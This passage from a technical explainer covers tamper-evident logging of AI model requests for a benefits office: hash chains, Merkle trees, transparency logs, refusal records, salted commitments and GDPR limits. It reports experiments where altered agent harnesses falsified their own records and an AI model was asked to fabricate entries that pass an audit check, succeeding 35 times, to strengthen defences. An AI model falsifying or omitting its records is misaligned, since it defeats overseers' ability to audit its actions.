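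The check can also succeed while the request goes to the wrong computer, because an attestation identifies a program, not a particular machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting traffic to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). WhatsApp's system was among those affected, even though Meta publishes the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs.

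In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used physical access to servers to defeat the enclave protections of both Intel and AMD, and forged attestations on Intel's. Both companies say their products are not meant to prevent attacks of this kind, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

That reply does little to reassure the office if the gateway company owns its servers, because the company under suspicion then has physical access to them. Renting servers from a large cloud company would keep the gateway company's staff away from them, but the office would have to trust the cloud company instead. Some attacks also don't need physical access. *SKYFALL* describes a flaw in AMD processors that lets a server's own privileged software read data from a protected virtual machine. The developer's software can refuse to connect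 to processors without recent security updates, as WhatsApp's now does, but this helps only if an update can fix the flaw, and no simple software update can fix the one behind DDRop.

As with a stolen signing key, outside timestamps protect only the records from before the operator learned to forge attestations.

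## Making altered and missing entries detectable

A gateway, a notary or an enclave produces evidence about one request at a time. The office receives that evidence as a list, which somebody has stored for months and could have edited or shortened. Signing each entry separately doesn't reveal that an entry was removed, because the remaining signatures stay valid.

### A hash chain over four claims

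In a hash chain, each hash is calculated from one entry and the hash before it. A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Each entry is a claim number followed by 1 for "approve" or 2 for "reject", so 6132 means the model recommended rejecting claim 0613.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if 6132 becomes 6131 |
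|---|---|---|---|
| 6111 | 6111 | 111 | 111 |
| 6121 | 3 × 111 + 6121 = 6454 | 454 | 454 |
| 6132 | 3 × 454 + 6132 = 7494 | 494 | 493 |
| 6141 | 3 × 494 + 6141 = 7623 | 623 | 620 |

Changing the rejection to an approval changes every hash from that entry onwards. In the toy version, somebody could cancel the difference by adjusting the next entry, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256. If the office wrote down 623 in March, it can detect the edit in June even if the developer has recalculated the whole chain.

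Without that outside value, the office could not detect a shortened log either. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the developer deletes the last entry, the other three still end correctly in 494. The office therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source other than the log.

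In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a recorder for AI agents by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It did not expose tampering with the last event, because no later entry contained that event's hash.

The chain can cover hashes of the texts instead of the texts. A company that must delete a claimant's data can then erase the text while keeping the chain verifiable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes this for agents' logs.

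### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

To prove with a chain that claim 0613 is in the log, the developer has to supply every later entry, or at least its hash. A Merkle tree needs far less. It hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries, which could be claims 0610 to 0616:

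```
                root
            /          \
        k                  l
     /     \             /   \
   g         h         i       j
  /  \      /  \      /  \     |
 a    b    c    d    e    f    |
0610 0611 0612 0613 0614 0615 0616
```

Here a is the hash of the entry for claim 0610, g is the hash of a and b joined, and so on. If somebody edits the entry for claim 0613, then d, h, k and the root change, while the other hashes stay the same.

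To prove that the entry is in the log, the log's operator gives the claimant the hashes c, g and l. The claimant hashes the entry to get d, combines d with c to get h, h with g to get k, and k with l to get the root. If this root matches the one the office received in March, the entry is in the log unaltered. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't include the text of anyone else's claim.

An inclusion proof for a log of 1,040 entries needs at most 11 hashes, which take up 352 bytes at 32 bytes each. The tree splits at the largest power of two below the total, so the first 1,024 entries form one part and the last 16 form another. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, a proof for an entry in the larger part needs ten hashes to reach the top of that part and one more for the smaller part. A proof for one of the last 16 entries needs only five hashes. For a log of a million entries, a proof would need at most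 20.

### Catching an operator with two histories

The operator periodically signs a summary containing the root, the number of entries and the time. A consistency proof shows that the operator only added entries to the log between two summaries.

Suppose the office received a summary with root k when the log had four entries. Three entries later, the operator sends a new summary and the hash l. The office hashes k and l together and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, the new tree would contain a different k and the comparison would fail. Checking growth from three entries to seven takes four hashes (c, d, g and l), because three entries don't fill a complete part of the tree. For a log of 1,040 entries, a check needs at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

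A dishonest operator can still keep two trees. It might show the office a log in which the request for claim 0613 lacks the payslips, and show the claimant one in which the request contains them. Each tree grows consistently and passes every check, so the office and the claimant can discover the deception only by comparing their summaries. If they hold two signed summaries with the same number of entries but different roots, the operator's signatures are evidence that it kept two trees.

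The office and the claimant need to compare their log summaries over a channel that the operator doesn't control. *Fortress* (2026) explains that if users' messages all pass through the server they want to audit, the server can replace a summary on the way. Signing the messages doesn't help if the users also get each other's keys from that server. The office and the claimant can avoid the problem by reading their summaries to each other over the telephone.

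### Certificate Transparency as a model

Certificate Transparency uses these trees to monitor the companies that issue TLS certificates. If such a company gave a thief a certificate for a bank's website, the thief could impersonate the bank. All major browsers support the system, which works in four steps:

1. The issuer submits a new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
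3. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't come with promises from enough logs.
4. Monitors download the logs and alert the owners of websites to certificates they didn't request.

*How will Certificate Transparency Logs be Audited in Practice?* (agwa.name, 2018) points out that issuers could leave bad certificates out of the logs if browsers accepted unlogged ones. The benefits office could similarly tell caseworkers to ignore any recommendation that arrives without a log's signed promise. The developer could then no longer use an unlogged rejection against a claimant, but it could still hide a request whose answer it never passed on.

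A log can also fail to include a certificate it promised to add. Anyone who holds the promise can check by requesting an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, it has broken the promise. Browsers don't make these requests, partly because each one would reveal to the log which website the user was visiting. Chrome instead sends Google's monitor a random selection of certificates and promises from users who have agreed to this.

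*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) analysed both forms of checking with a program that searches for attacks on protocols. Sending the certificates and promises to an honest monitor is enough to identify a dishonest issuer, even when the log is dishonest too. Exchanging only summaries exposes a log with two histories, but doesn't reveal what the hidden certificate contained. The office should therefore keep receipts for individual requests as well as the log's summaries.

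Most known failures of these logs appear to have been accidents. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 between 2016 and 2025 and attributes only one to a security compromise. In six, a log broke its promise to include a certificate, and in four, it issued inconsistent summaries. A common cause was software that accepted a certificate and added it to the tree later. In 2021, a single flipped bit damaged the hash of one entry in a log run by DigiCert. Monitors noticed, but *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) explains that nobody could repair the log because the repair required a text that matched the damaged hash. Entering each request in two independent logs would protect the office against such an accident.

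Certificate Transparency also depends on people who respond when a check fails. Chrome's security engineers take turns responding and aim to do so within 24 hours, according to a presentation on transparency.dev. A benefits office would have to pay somebody to do the same.

### What a blockchain adds

An operator can't show different summaries to different people if it has to publish each one where everybody sees the same copy. The Agent Flight Recorder uses a public blockchain for this. It collects 100 events into a batch, builds a Merkle tree over them, and hashes the tree's root together with the result from the previous batch:

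```
R_t = SHA-256( root of batch t || R_(t-1) )
```

The system writes only R_t and a link to the previous value to the blockchain, so no text becomes public. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten alternative versions of a log's history, each from a different starting point. Checking the hash chain and the tree exposed none of them because each version was internally consistent, but comparing them with the values on the blockchain exposed all ten.

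Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Every hundredth event took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to prepare a blockchain transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing fees on a test network and projected that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a layer-2 network, which settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk.

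The benefits office sends about 50 requests per working day, so a batch of 100 would take two days to fill, and the developer could alter it in the meantime. At the same prices, anchoring at the end of each working day, 22 times a month, would cost about $150 a month on Ethereum or five cents a month on a layer-2 network.

Whether the office needs a blockchain depends on whom the parties already trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral record-keeper. If they have agreed on one, a transparency log or a time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. The office and the developer can name a log in their contract, but the claimant never signed that contract. This is the best argument for a public ledger here, although the office could instead send its daily summary to a claimants' advice service at almost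 no cost.

Like timestamping, anchoring a record doesn't ensure that the record is true or that its text will survive. The claimant also has to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, the operator could anchor two histories under two accounts. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't aim for completeness, so the blockchain doesn't reveal a request that never reached the recorder.

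### Requests that nobody recorded

Suppose the developer's log for March contains 1,000 requests. The developer may have sent only those 1,000, or it may have sent 1,040 and left 40 out. The entries, hashes, signed summaries and blockchain values could be identical in both cases, so no test that uses only these records can distinguish a complete log from an incomplete one.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a proof of this argument. An auditor should confirm the claim that every action followed a rule only if some independent record would have revealed a violation. Disproving the claim takes only one authenticated violation. Zhao therefore allows three verdicts (supported, contradicted and undecidable) and wants the parties to agree before the audit on which records will decide the question and who writes them.

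In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and usually writes the only record of what happened. The altered harness left the model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14. Its own hash chain passed verification all 28 times. A separate program had recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, and comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsifications.

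In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues set their rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped material on its own in 19 of 28 runs. When the model's reply broke the harness's rules, for example by requesting several tools at once, SWE-agent rejected it without recording the reply or the rejection.

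The developer's log and the outside record have to be compared in both directions. Looking up each outside entry in the log reveals missing entries, and looking up each log entry in the outside record reveals fabricated ones. Each outside entry should also match only one entry in the log. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules of their check and asked it to add fabrications that would pass. It succeeded 35 times by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the record. After they limited each outside entry to one match, all 50 of its next attempts failed, but the stricter rule raised false alarms on two of 21 genuine records from another harness.

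### Four ways to obtain an outside count

**Numbering requests before they are answered.** The office can number the claims from 1 to 1,040 before it hands them over and require every log entry to carry its claim's number. The missing numbers then identify the 40 claims left out of the log. If the developer assigns the numbers when it writes the log, it can number the surviving entries from 1 to 1,000 and leave no gap. In *HANSARD* (2026), separate recorders number the entries on each channel between an agent and the services it uses. A gap reveals a deleted entry, but only on channels that a recorder covers. Removing the entries with the highest numbers leaves no gap, so somebody outside also needs to know the last number.

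**Giving receipts to users.** If each claimant receives a copy of the receipt along with the decision, the developer can't erase the record of a request by deleting its own copy. Figuera warns that the log's operator could also withhold receipts. He suggests adding heartbeat receipts, which are regular entries that appear even when nothing else happens. These would help distinguish an inactive agent from one whose actions went unrecorded, but he has not worked out the details.

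**Matching the log against the provider's bill.** If the log has 1,000 entries and the provider bills for 1,040 calls, 40 entries may be missing, or the developer may have sent 1,000 claims and repeated 40 of the calls after errors. A list of response identifiers from the provider would show which happened. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy was identical to their own record. The office would need the developer's permission to do the same, because the calls belong to the developer's account.

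**Sending test requests.** The office can submit a few invented claims, note when it did so, and check whether they appear in the log. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* describes a similar test for Certificate Transparency, where testers submit their own certificates and check that the logs publish them. This catches accidental failures, but a dishonest operator who recognizes the tests can log them correctly and omit other entries, so the invented claims should look like ordinary ones.

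A confirmed gap doesn't show what caused it. In one of Zhao's examples, a mail server delivered four messages from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao calls this undecidable and says the auditor should name the record that could settle it, such as one identifying the program that sent the message.

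### Checking a sample of 50 claims

The office has the full list of claims and can compare all 1,040 numbers in seconds. A claimants' advice service without that list could ask 50 randomly chosen claimants for their receipts and look for the matching entries.

Suppose 40 of the 1,040 entries are missing. The chance that the first claim has an entry is 1,000 in 1,040. If it does, 999 of the remaining 1,039 claims have entries, and so on. The chance of choosing 50 claims and finding every entry is the product of 50 such fractions:

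```
P(all 50 present)  = 1000/1040 × 999/1039 × ... × 951/991 ≈ 0.13
P(at least 1 gap)  = 1 − 0.13 ≈ 0.87
```

The sample therefore reveals a gap with a probability of about 87%. A sample of 74 raises this to 95%, and 111 to 99%.

For a large log, a simpler formula is accurate enough. If a share p of the entries is missing and the service checks n entries, the chance of finding a gap is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Treitz uses the same expression for the chance that Chrome's random checks catch an attack, with p as the chance of checking any one certificate and n as the number of false certificates. Here the formula gives 86%, which is slightly too low because it assumes the service could check the same claim twice, which it never does.

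Sampling is a poor way to find a single deletion. If only claim 0613 were missing, a sample of 50 would have a 4.8% chance of including it. The service should also choose the sample after the developer has committed to its log, or the developer could fill in those 50 entries and leave the other gaps.

### Recording refusals before the decision

Software might log a request only when it has an answer to save, so refusals and errors are especially likely to be missing. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026), an IETF draft last updated on 24 October 2026, proposes a remedy based on SCITT, an IETF architecture for registering signed statements in transparency logs. The draft cites an incident in January 2026 in which the AI system Grok produced millions of harmful images while its provider maintained that its safeguards were working, and outsiders could not check whether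 it had refused anything.

The service first records an attempt, which contains a hash of the request, before any safety check begins. It later records exactly one outcome for that attempt: an answer, a refusal or an error. An auditor can then check that

```
attempts = answers + refusals + errors
```

Suppose the developer's 40 missing entries were 25 refusals and 15 errors. A complete log would contain 1,040 attempts, matching the total of 1,000 answers, 25 refusals and 15 errors. If the developer deleted only the records of the refusals, 25 attempts would have no outcome. If it deleted those attempts too, the log would contain 1,015 attempts, 1,000 answers and 15 errors, and the totals would match again.

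Because of this weakness, which Kamimura acknowledges, attempts have to enter an outside log promptly. The draft suggests registering entries daily for voluntary use and within seconds where accountability matters most. With daily registration, the developer has until the evening to remove an embarrassing pair. An attempt that nobody registered will not appear in the log, so the office still needs its own count of 1,040.

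The equation also depends on the software sorting the outcomes correctly, and it may count a refusal in ordinary prose as an answer.

The draft is one person's proposal and has no official standing, and Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else. A related draft, IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), defines signed records of whole conversations with agents for the same kind of log. Other designs leave out refusals. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for agents' use of tools that records only accepted requests in its Merkle tree, so an auditor could not use the tree to count rejected requests.

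### When a record counts as stored

Recording the attempt first doesn't help if the recorder crashes before the entry reaches the disk. Computers normally hold new data in memory before writing it to disk, because disks are slower. If the recorder confirms an entry while it is still only in memory, a power cut can erase the entry even though the developer has a receipt.

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how waiting for confirmation of a write to disk affects performance. His recorder, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, checks a request against a fixed policy, writes an entry and returns a signed receipt. The receipt records whether the computer had confirmed the write to disk. The figures below are for an Apple M4 Pro computer handling four 2,048-byte requests at a time.

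| When the recorder responds | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| After the policy check, without a log | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| After passing the entry to the operating system | 141.9 microseconds | 27,193 |
| After the computer confirms the write to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk made each request about 113 times slower. Handling more requests at once didn't increase total throughput, because the recorder writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. The median delay was about 4 milliseconds with one request at a time and 32 milliseconds with eight.

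For the benefits office, even a 32-millisecond delay is negligible because the model takes seconds to answer, and the recorder could store a month's 1,040 requests in under five seconds. The office should therefore insist on receipts that confirm the write to disk, and the software should wait for one before it sends the request to the model. A crash would then leave a record of the attempt without an outcome, instead of no entry at all. A provider that handles thousands of requests per second would need to use several recorders or write entries in groups.

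If a write fails, Beshane's recorder stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. The office would have to decide whether claims should wait during a stoppage or go ahead unrecorded.

After a restart, the recorder checks the numbering and contents of its stored entries, which took 0.67 seconds for 100,000 entries. This check can't detect that someone has replaced the entire log with an older, shorter copy, because that copy is also valid, but a recent signed summary held by the office would reveal the replacement. The recorder also confirms storage on only one computer, so a fire could destroy both the log and its disk. Keeping a copy of the entries elsewhere protects against this loss.

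## Deciding what the record may reveal

The office also has to decide what each copy of the log contains, who can read it and when somebody deletes it.

### Why request logs are sensitive

The request for claim 0613 contains the claimant's name, identity number, payslips and a doctor's letter. It also contains the developer's instructions to the model, which a competitor could copy and an applicant could use to tailor a claim. The developer sends its access key for the provider's service with the request. Anyone who found that key in a log could send requests at the developer's expense, and the provider would attribute them to the developer. A recorder should therefore discard the key before it hashes or stores anything.

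Every company that a request passes through can keep a copy, and users may not know who reads it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that other companies' staff review ChatGPT conversations without the users' consent.

A stored conversation can become public even if its keeper objects. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered that most of one user's ChatGPT conversations go on the public court record, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The user had killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge that February, and the province of British Columbia and others are suing OpenAI for not warning the police. OpenAI wanted the material sealed, citing a Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications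 and privacy considerations in British Columbia. The judge rejected all three arguments and let OpenAI hide only one name and practical instructions for making weapons.

### Full text, encrypted text or hashes

An outside log of full texts is the easiest to use in a dispute, because the office can open the entry for claim 0613 and read it, but anyone who breaks into the log can read it too. If the log holds encrypted texts, a thief also needs the key. If it holds only hashes, there is no text to steal, but somebody has to produce the original in June, and a developer that doesn't want the original seen can delete it.

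For decisions that people can appeal, the office's best option is probably to keep only hashes in the log and have a separate keeper, outside the developer's control, hold the encrypted texts.

Whoever has the key decides who reads the texts. A developer with the only key can refuse to open an entry, and a keeper with both the texts and the key can read everything. The office can avoid both problems by splitting the key with the appeals tribunal. Suppose the key is the single digit 7. The office receives a random digit, say 4, and the tribunal receives 3, because 4 + 3 = 7. (If a sum passes 9, they drop the ten.) Neither digit alone narrows down the key, since the other could be anything. The same method works for a real key of 256 bits. But if either party loses its share, nobody can read the texts again, so a scheme in which any two of three shares are enough is safer.

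### Guessing the text behind a hash

Replacing texts with hashes doesn't make a log anonymous, because anyone can hash likely texts, such as "approve" and "reject", and see which one matches, as with the enclave gateway's closing record.

A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possible values. An ordinary laptop can compute ten million hashes per second, so it can try them all in 100 seconds. A date of birth is even easier to recover from its hash, because a century has about 36,500 days.

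The full request for claim 0613 is far too long to guess from nothing, but an employee may already have all of it except the claimant's monthly income. An income of up to 5,000, to the nearest cent, has about 500,000 possible values. Hashing the 25 KB request takes roughly 400 times as long as hashing a few words, but the laptop could still try every value in about 20 seconds.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the privacy regulators of the European Union's member states. According to its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), plain hashes generally don't keep personal data confidential enough for a public blockchain.

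### Adding a secret random value

The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value that the recorder joins to the text before hashing it:

```
commitment = SHA-256( salt || text )
```

With a salt of 32 random bytes, someone who wants to test whether the answer was "reject" also has to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. No computer could try a meaningful fraction of them. This protection works only if the salt stays secret. The optional nonce in AEX, for example, does not protect against anyone who has the response, because the signer repeats the nonce in it.

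Each entry also needs its own salt. If all 1,040 answers shared one, every "reject" would have the same hash, and a reader who knew that one neighbour's claim had failed could pick out all the other failures. A keyed hash uses one secret key for every entry, which avoids storing 1,040 salts. The recorder can include a serial number with each answer so that equal answers give different hashes. But deleting the key makes every entry uncheckable, so the office couldn't erase just one claimant by deleting it.

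If everyone who had the salt for claim 0613 loses it, nobody can show that even a perfect copy of the March request matches the commitment. A developer that regretted the record might discard the salt. The gateway should therefore send the salt to the office along with the receipt, and the contract should count a missing salt against the company that was supposed to keep it.

A future weakness in SHA-256 might let someone recover information from a salted hash. The EDPB also describes commitments that are "perfectly hiding", meaning no amount of computing reveals the text. In a toy version, "approve" has the value 1, "reject" has the value 2, and r is a random whole number from 0 to 10. The commitment is the remainder when 2 × value + 5 × r is divided by 11.

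- "Reject" with r = 3 gives 4 + 15 = 19, and the remainder is 8.
- "Approve" with r = 10 gives 2 + 50 = 52, and the remainder is also 8.

Someone who sees only the 8 can't tell which answer it stands for, however long they calculate. But in the toy version the developer could commit to "reject" in March and then claim in June that r had been 10, which would make the 8 stand for a different answer. Common real versions use numbers for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second r that works, although a large enough quantum computer could find one. A breakthrough in computing would threaten the evidence in such a scheme but not the privacy, whereas with a salted hash it might threaten both. For a record whose main purpose is to settle disputes, the salted hash seems the better choice.

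### How long to keep an entry and who may open it

The office needs to keep the texts and salts until the last possible appeal has ended, which may take longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. Once appeals are over, the texts are mostly a liability. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a big part of collecting less data is keeping it for less time.

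The office should also write down who may open an entry, and on what grounds, before anyone asks. An appeal might permit access only to the entry for that claim, an audit to a random sample, and a court order to whatever entries it names. If the office also logs who opens each entry, when and why, there will be a record when an employee looks up an ex-partner.

Someone who can read the texts may also have to decide when to act on them, which a log keeper without the key would never have to do. Infobae reports that OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge user's first account in June 2025 over violent content, but judged that the material didn't meet its threshold for telling the police, an "imminent and credible" risk. That decision is now central to the lawsuits.

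### What each party sees of claim 0613

Selective disclosure means showing some parts of a committed record and proving they are unaltered, while hiding the rest. The gateway has to prepare for this when it commits the record. If it signs one hash of the whole request, as AEX does in its full mode, anyone checking that hash later needs the whole text.

Suppose the gateway instead divides each exchange into seven labelled parts and gives each part its own salt:

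```
c_i  = SHA-256( salt_i || part i )
root = SHA-256( label_1 || c_1 || label_2 || c_2 || ... || label_7 || c_7 )
```

The gateway signs the root and sends the salts to the office with the receipt. Seven salts of 32 bytes for each of 1,040 claims come to about 233 kilobytes. When the claimant appeals, the office and the developer open these parts:

| Part | Claimant | Appeals officer at the office | Auditor |
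|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's instructions | Hidden | Hidden | Text |
| 2. Eligibility rules | Text | Text | Text |
| 3. Name and identity number | Text | Text | Hidden |
| 4. Income documents | Text | Text | Text |
| 5. Doctor's letter | Text | Hidden | Hidden |
| 6. Model name and settings | Text | Text | Text |
| 7. Model's answer | Text | Text | Text |

The claimant receives the text and salt of parts 2 to 7, but only the hash c_1 for the first part. The claimant's software calculates the other six hashes, joins them with c_1 and the labels, and compares the result with the root in the gateway's receipt. If a single letter of the payslips has changed since March, the comparison fails. If the developer's software cut the payslips before sending the request, the claimant can see that part 4 doesn't contain them without reading the developer's instructions.

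The appeals officer doesn't need the doctor's letter for a dispute about income. The auditor has to read the developer's instructions but doesn't need the identity number. But payslips usually carry a name, so hiding part 3 doesn't keep the claimant's name from the auditor. The gateway could divide the documents further, but only before signing.

With a notarised connection, the developer can choose after the session what to hide. According to TLSNotary, the developer can also prove in zero knowledge that a hidden part has a certain property. It might prove, for example, that its hidden instructions match the version the office approved in January. The appeals officer would then know which instructions applied without receiving another copy.

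### How a genuine extract can mislead

Suppose part 4 does contain the payslips. The claimant reads the eligibility rules, the payslips and the answer that there is no proof of income, checks the root, and concludes that the model overlooked the documents. But this time the sentence about old payslips is in the developer's instructions, which the developer has withheld as a trade secret. The claimant therefore blames the wrong party, even though everything they read is genuine.

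An earlier message in a conversation can change the meaning of an answer just as much. For example, "Yes, stop taking the tablets" is alarming if the user asked a chatbot for medical advice, but not if the user asked it to write a villain's line in a play.

Hiding single words is more dangerous than hiding whole documents. "The file contains ▇▇ proof of income" could mean that the file has the proof or that it doesn't. The office can prevent this by defining the parts of the record in advance and allowing the developer to hide only complete ones. The labels also help, because the claimant can at least see from them that instructions exist and that somebody has withheld them. A rough length for each hidden part would show whether the instructions run to one line or ten pages.

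None of this reveals the hidden instructions to the claimant. The question that matters in the appeal is whether anything in part 1 could have led the model to disregard the payslips. Someone who has read the instructions has to answer it, and in this example only the auditor can. The office should therefore treat an extract with hidden instructions as incomplete evidence about the model's mistake until the auditor has answered in writing.

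### Erasing data from a log that only grows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, limits what the office may keep. The office may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose (minimisation), and must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them (storage limitation). In certain cases, people can also demand that it erase their data. A hash chain or transparency log, by contrast, is useful because nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

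The EDPB's blockchain guidelines deal with the most extreme version of this conflict. The board published a draft in April 2025 and adopted the final text on 7 July 2026, with very few changes, according to Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. The EDPB doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for keeping personal data. It accepts the lifetime of a blockchain as a retention period only if the purpose requires keeping the data that long. If the designers made no provision for deletion, complying might mean deleting the entire blockchain.

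The guidelines do not rule out a log of commitments. The EDPB prefers a blockchain to hold only proof that certain data existed, such as a keyed hash or a commitment, with the data stored elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the office deletes the text and the salt. The commitment stays in the log, but nobody can connect its 32 bytes with a claimant, and the chain of hashes still passes every check.

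This solution is not certain to work. The EDPB treats the hash as personal data until the office deletes the salt, and it treats encrypted data as personal data too. Deleting the key to an encrypted text helps only as long as nobody has a copy of the key and nobody breaks the encryption, which is hard to guarantee for a text that stays on a public ledger for decades. In its guidelines, the EDPB recommends keyed hashes where an organisation has to put personal data on a blockchain, but it later advises against recording hashed personal data there at all, because erasure and correction are so difficult. The office can avoid the question by not using a public ledger.

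Deleting the texts and salts is also not enough if the log still lists "claim 0613, 12 March, 14:02", because the EDPB applies retention periods to identifiers as well as contents. But the office needs the claim numbers to find missing entries. It can give each claim a random reference, write only that reference in the log, and keep the list linking references to claims in its own files. It can then count all 1,040 references while appeals are possible and delete the list afterwards.

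A claimant might ask for erasure while the appeal is still running, or the developer might say that one did. The right to erasure doesn't cover data that somebody needs to establish or defend a legal claim, so the office could keep the record of 12 March until the dispute ends. Each deletion should leave a dated entry that gives the reason without naming the claimant. Otherwise nobody could later tell whether a salt was lawfully erased or the developer destroyed it the day after the appeal arrived. Corrections can work similarly. The EDPB accepts that adding an entry to cancel an earlier one is sometimes enough, even though the earlier one remains visible.

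The GDPR applies to an outside keeper's salted hashes only if they are personal data for that keeper. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation, explains that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on whether the organisation can identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The office has the texts and salts, so the hashes are personal data in its hands. A time-stamping authority that receives a salted hash from a stranger, and has no realistic way to get the salt, may hold anonymous data.

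A contract alone can't turn the office's log keeper into such a stranger. Under the draft, if the keeper works on the office's behalf, the data are assessed from the office's point of view and remain personal. A clause forbidding the keeper to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal prohibition either, because the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB also warns against arguing that the keeper has no motive to identify anyone, since identification can happen by accident.

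The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write this test into the GDPR. LexBlog's *EDPB guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the member states' version dropped the change, and that it was still uncertain in July whether the change would be adopted.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted. The Times hoped to find answers that reproduced its articles.

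OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists whom the order affected. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, along with requests sent through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The order suspended these deletions for the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for ordinary API customers. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or to API customers with zero-retention contracts. A benefits developer with an ordinary API account could therefore have told claimants that the provider deletes their files after 30 days, and been wrong through no fault of its own. OpenAI stored the data separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team.

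TechRound reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed an order on 9 October 2025 ending the duty, effective 26 September. OpenAI said it would keep storing some user data from April to September 2025 because the Times still demanded it, but no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The parties then argued over which conversations the publishers could read. The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, as Lee recounts in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Its objection opened by arguing that the publishers had conceded that over 99.99% of the 20 million had nothing to do with their claim of copied output (OpenAI, 2025). That would leave fewer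 than 2,000 relevant conversations.

Judge Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers replace the originals in the market. Conversations that don't copy any article are still relevant to that question. A keyword search would have removed the context, much as the developer does when it withholds its instructions. Judge Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy but, Lee reports, found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the use of the material protected it adequately.

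Removing the details caused the next dispute. Ten days later, Judge Wang called the extent of OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them quickly and redact less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). In March she also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*).

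On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The New York Times (2026) and the other publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable by compressing them, replaced millions of the logs they had requested with others, and redacted the sample until it was unusable. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to Moreno (2026), *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

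Salted commitments could have settled part of this argument without exposing any conversations. If OpenAI had sent an outsider a commitment for each conversation as it took place, the publishers could have chosen 20 million positions at random and checked each text they received against its commitment. A substituted conversation wouldn't match, and a deleted one would leave a position without a text. The commitments for the whole sample would take up 640 megabytes. A judge, or somebody else both sides accept, would still have had to decide how much to redact.

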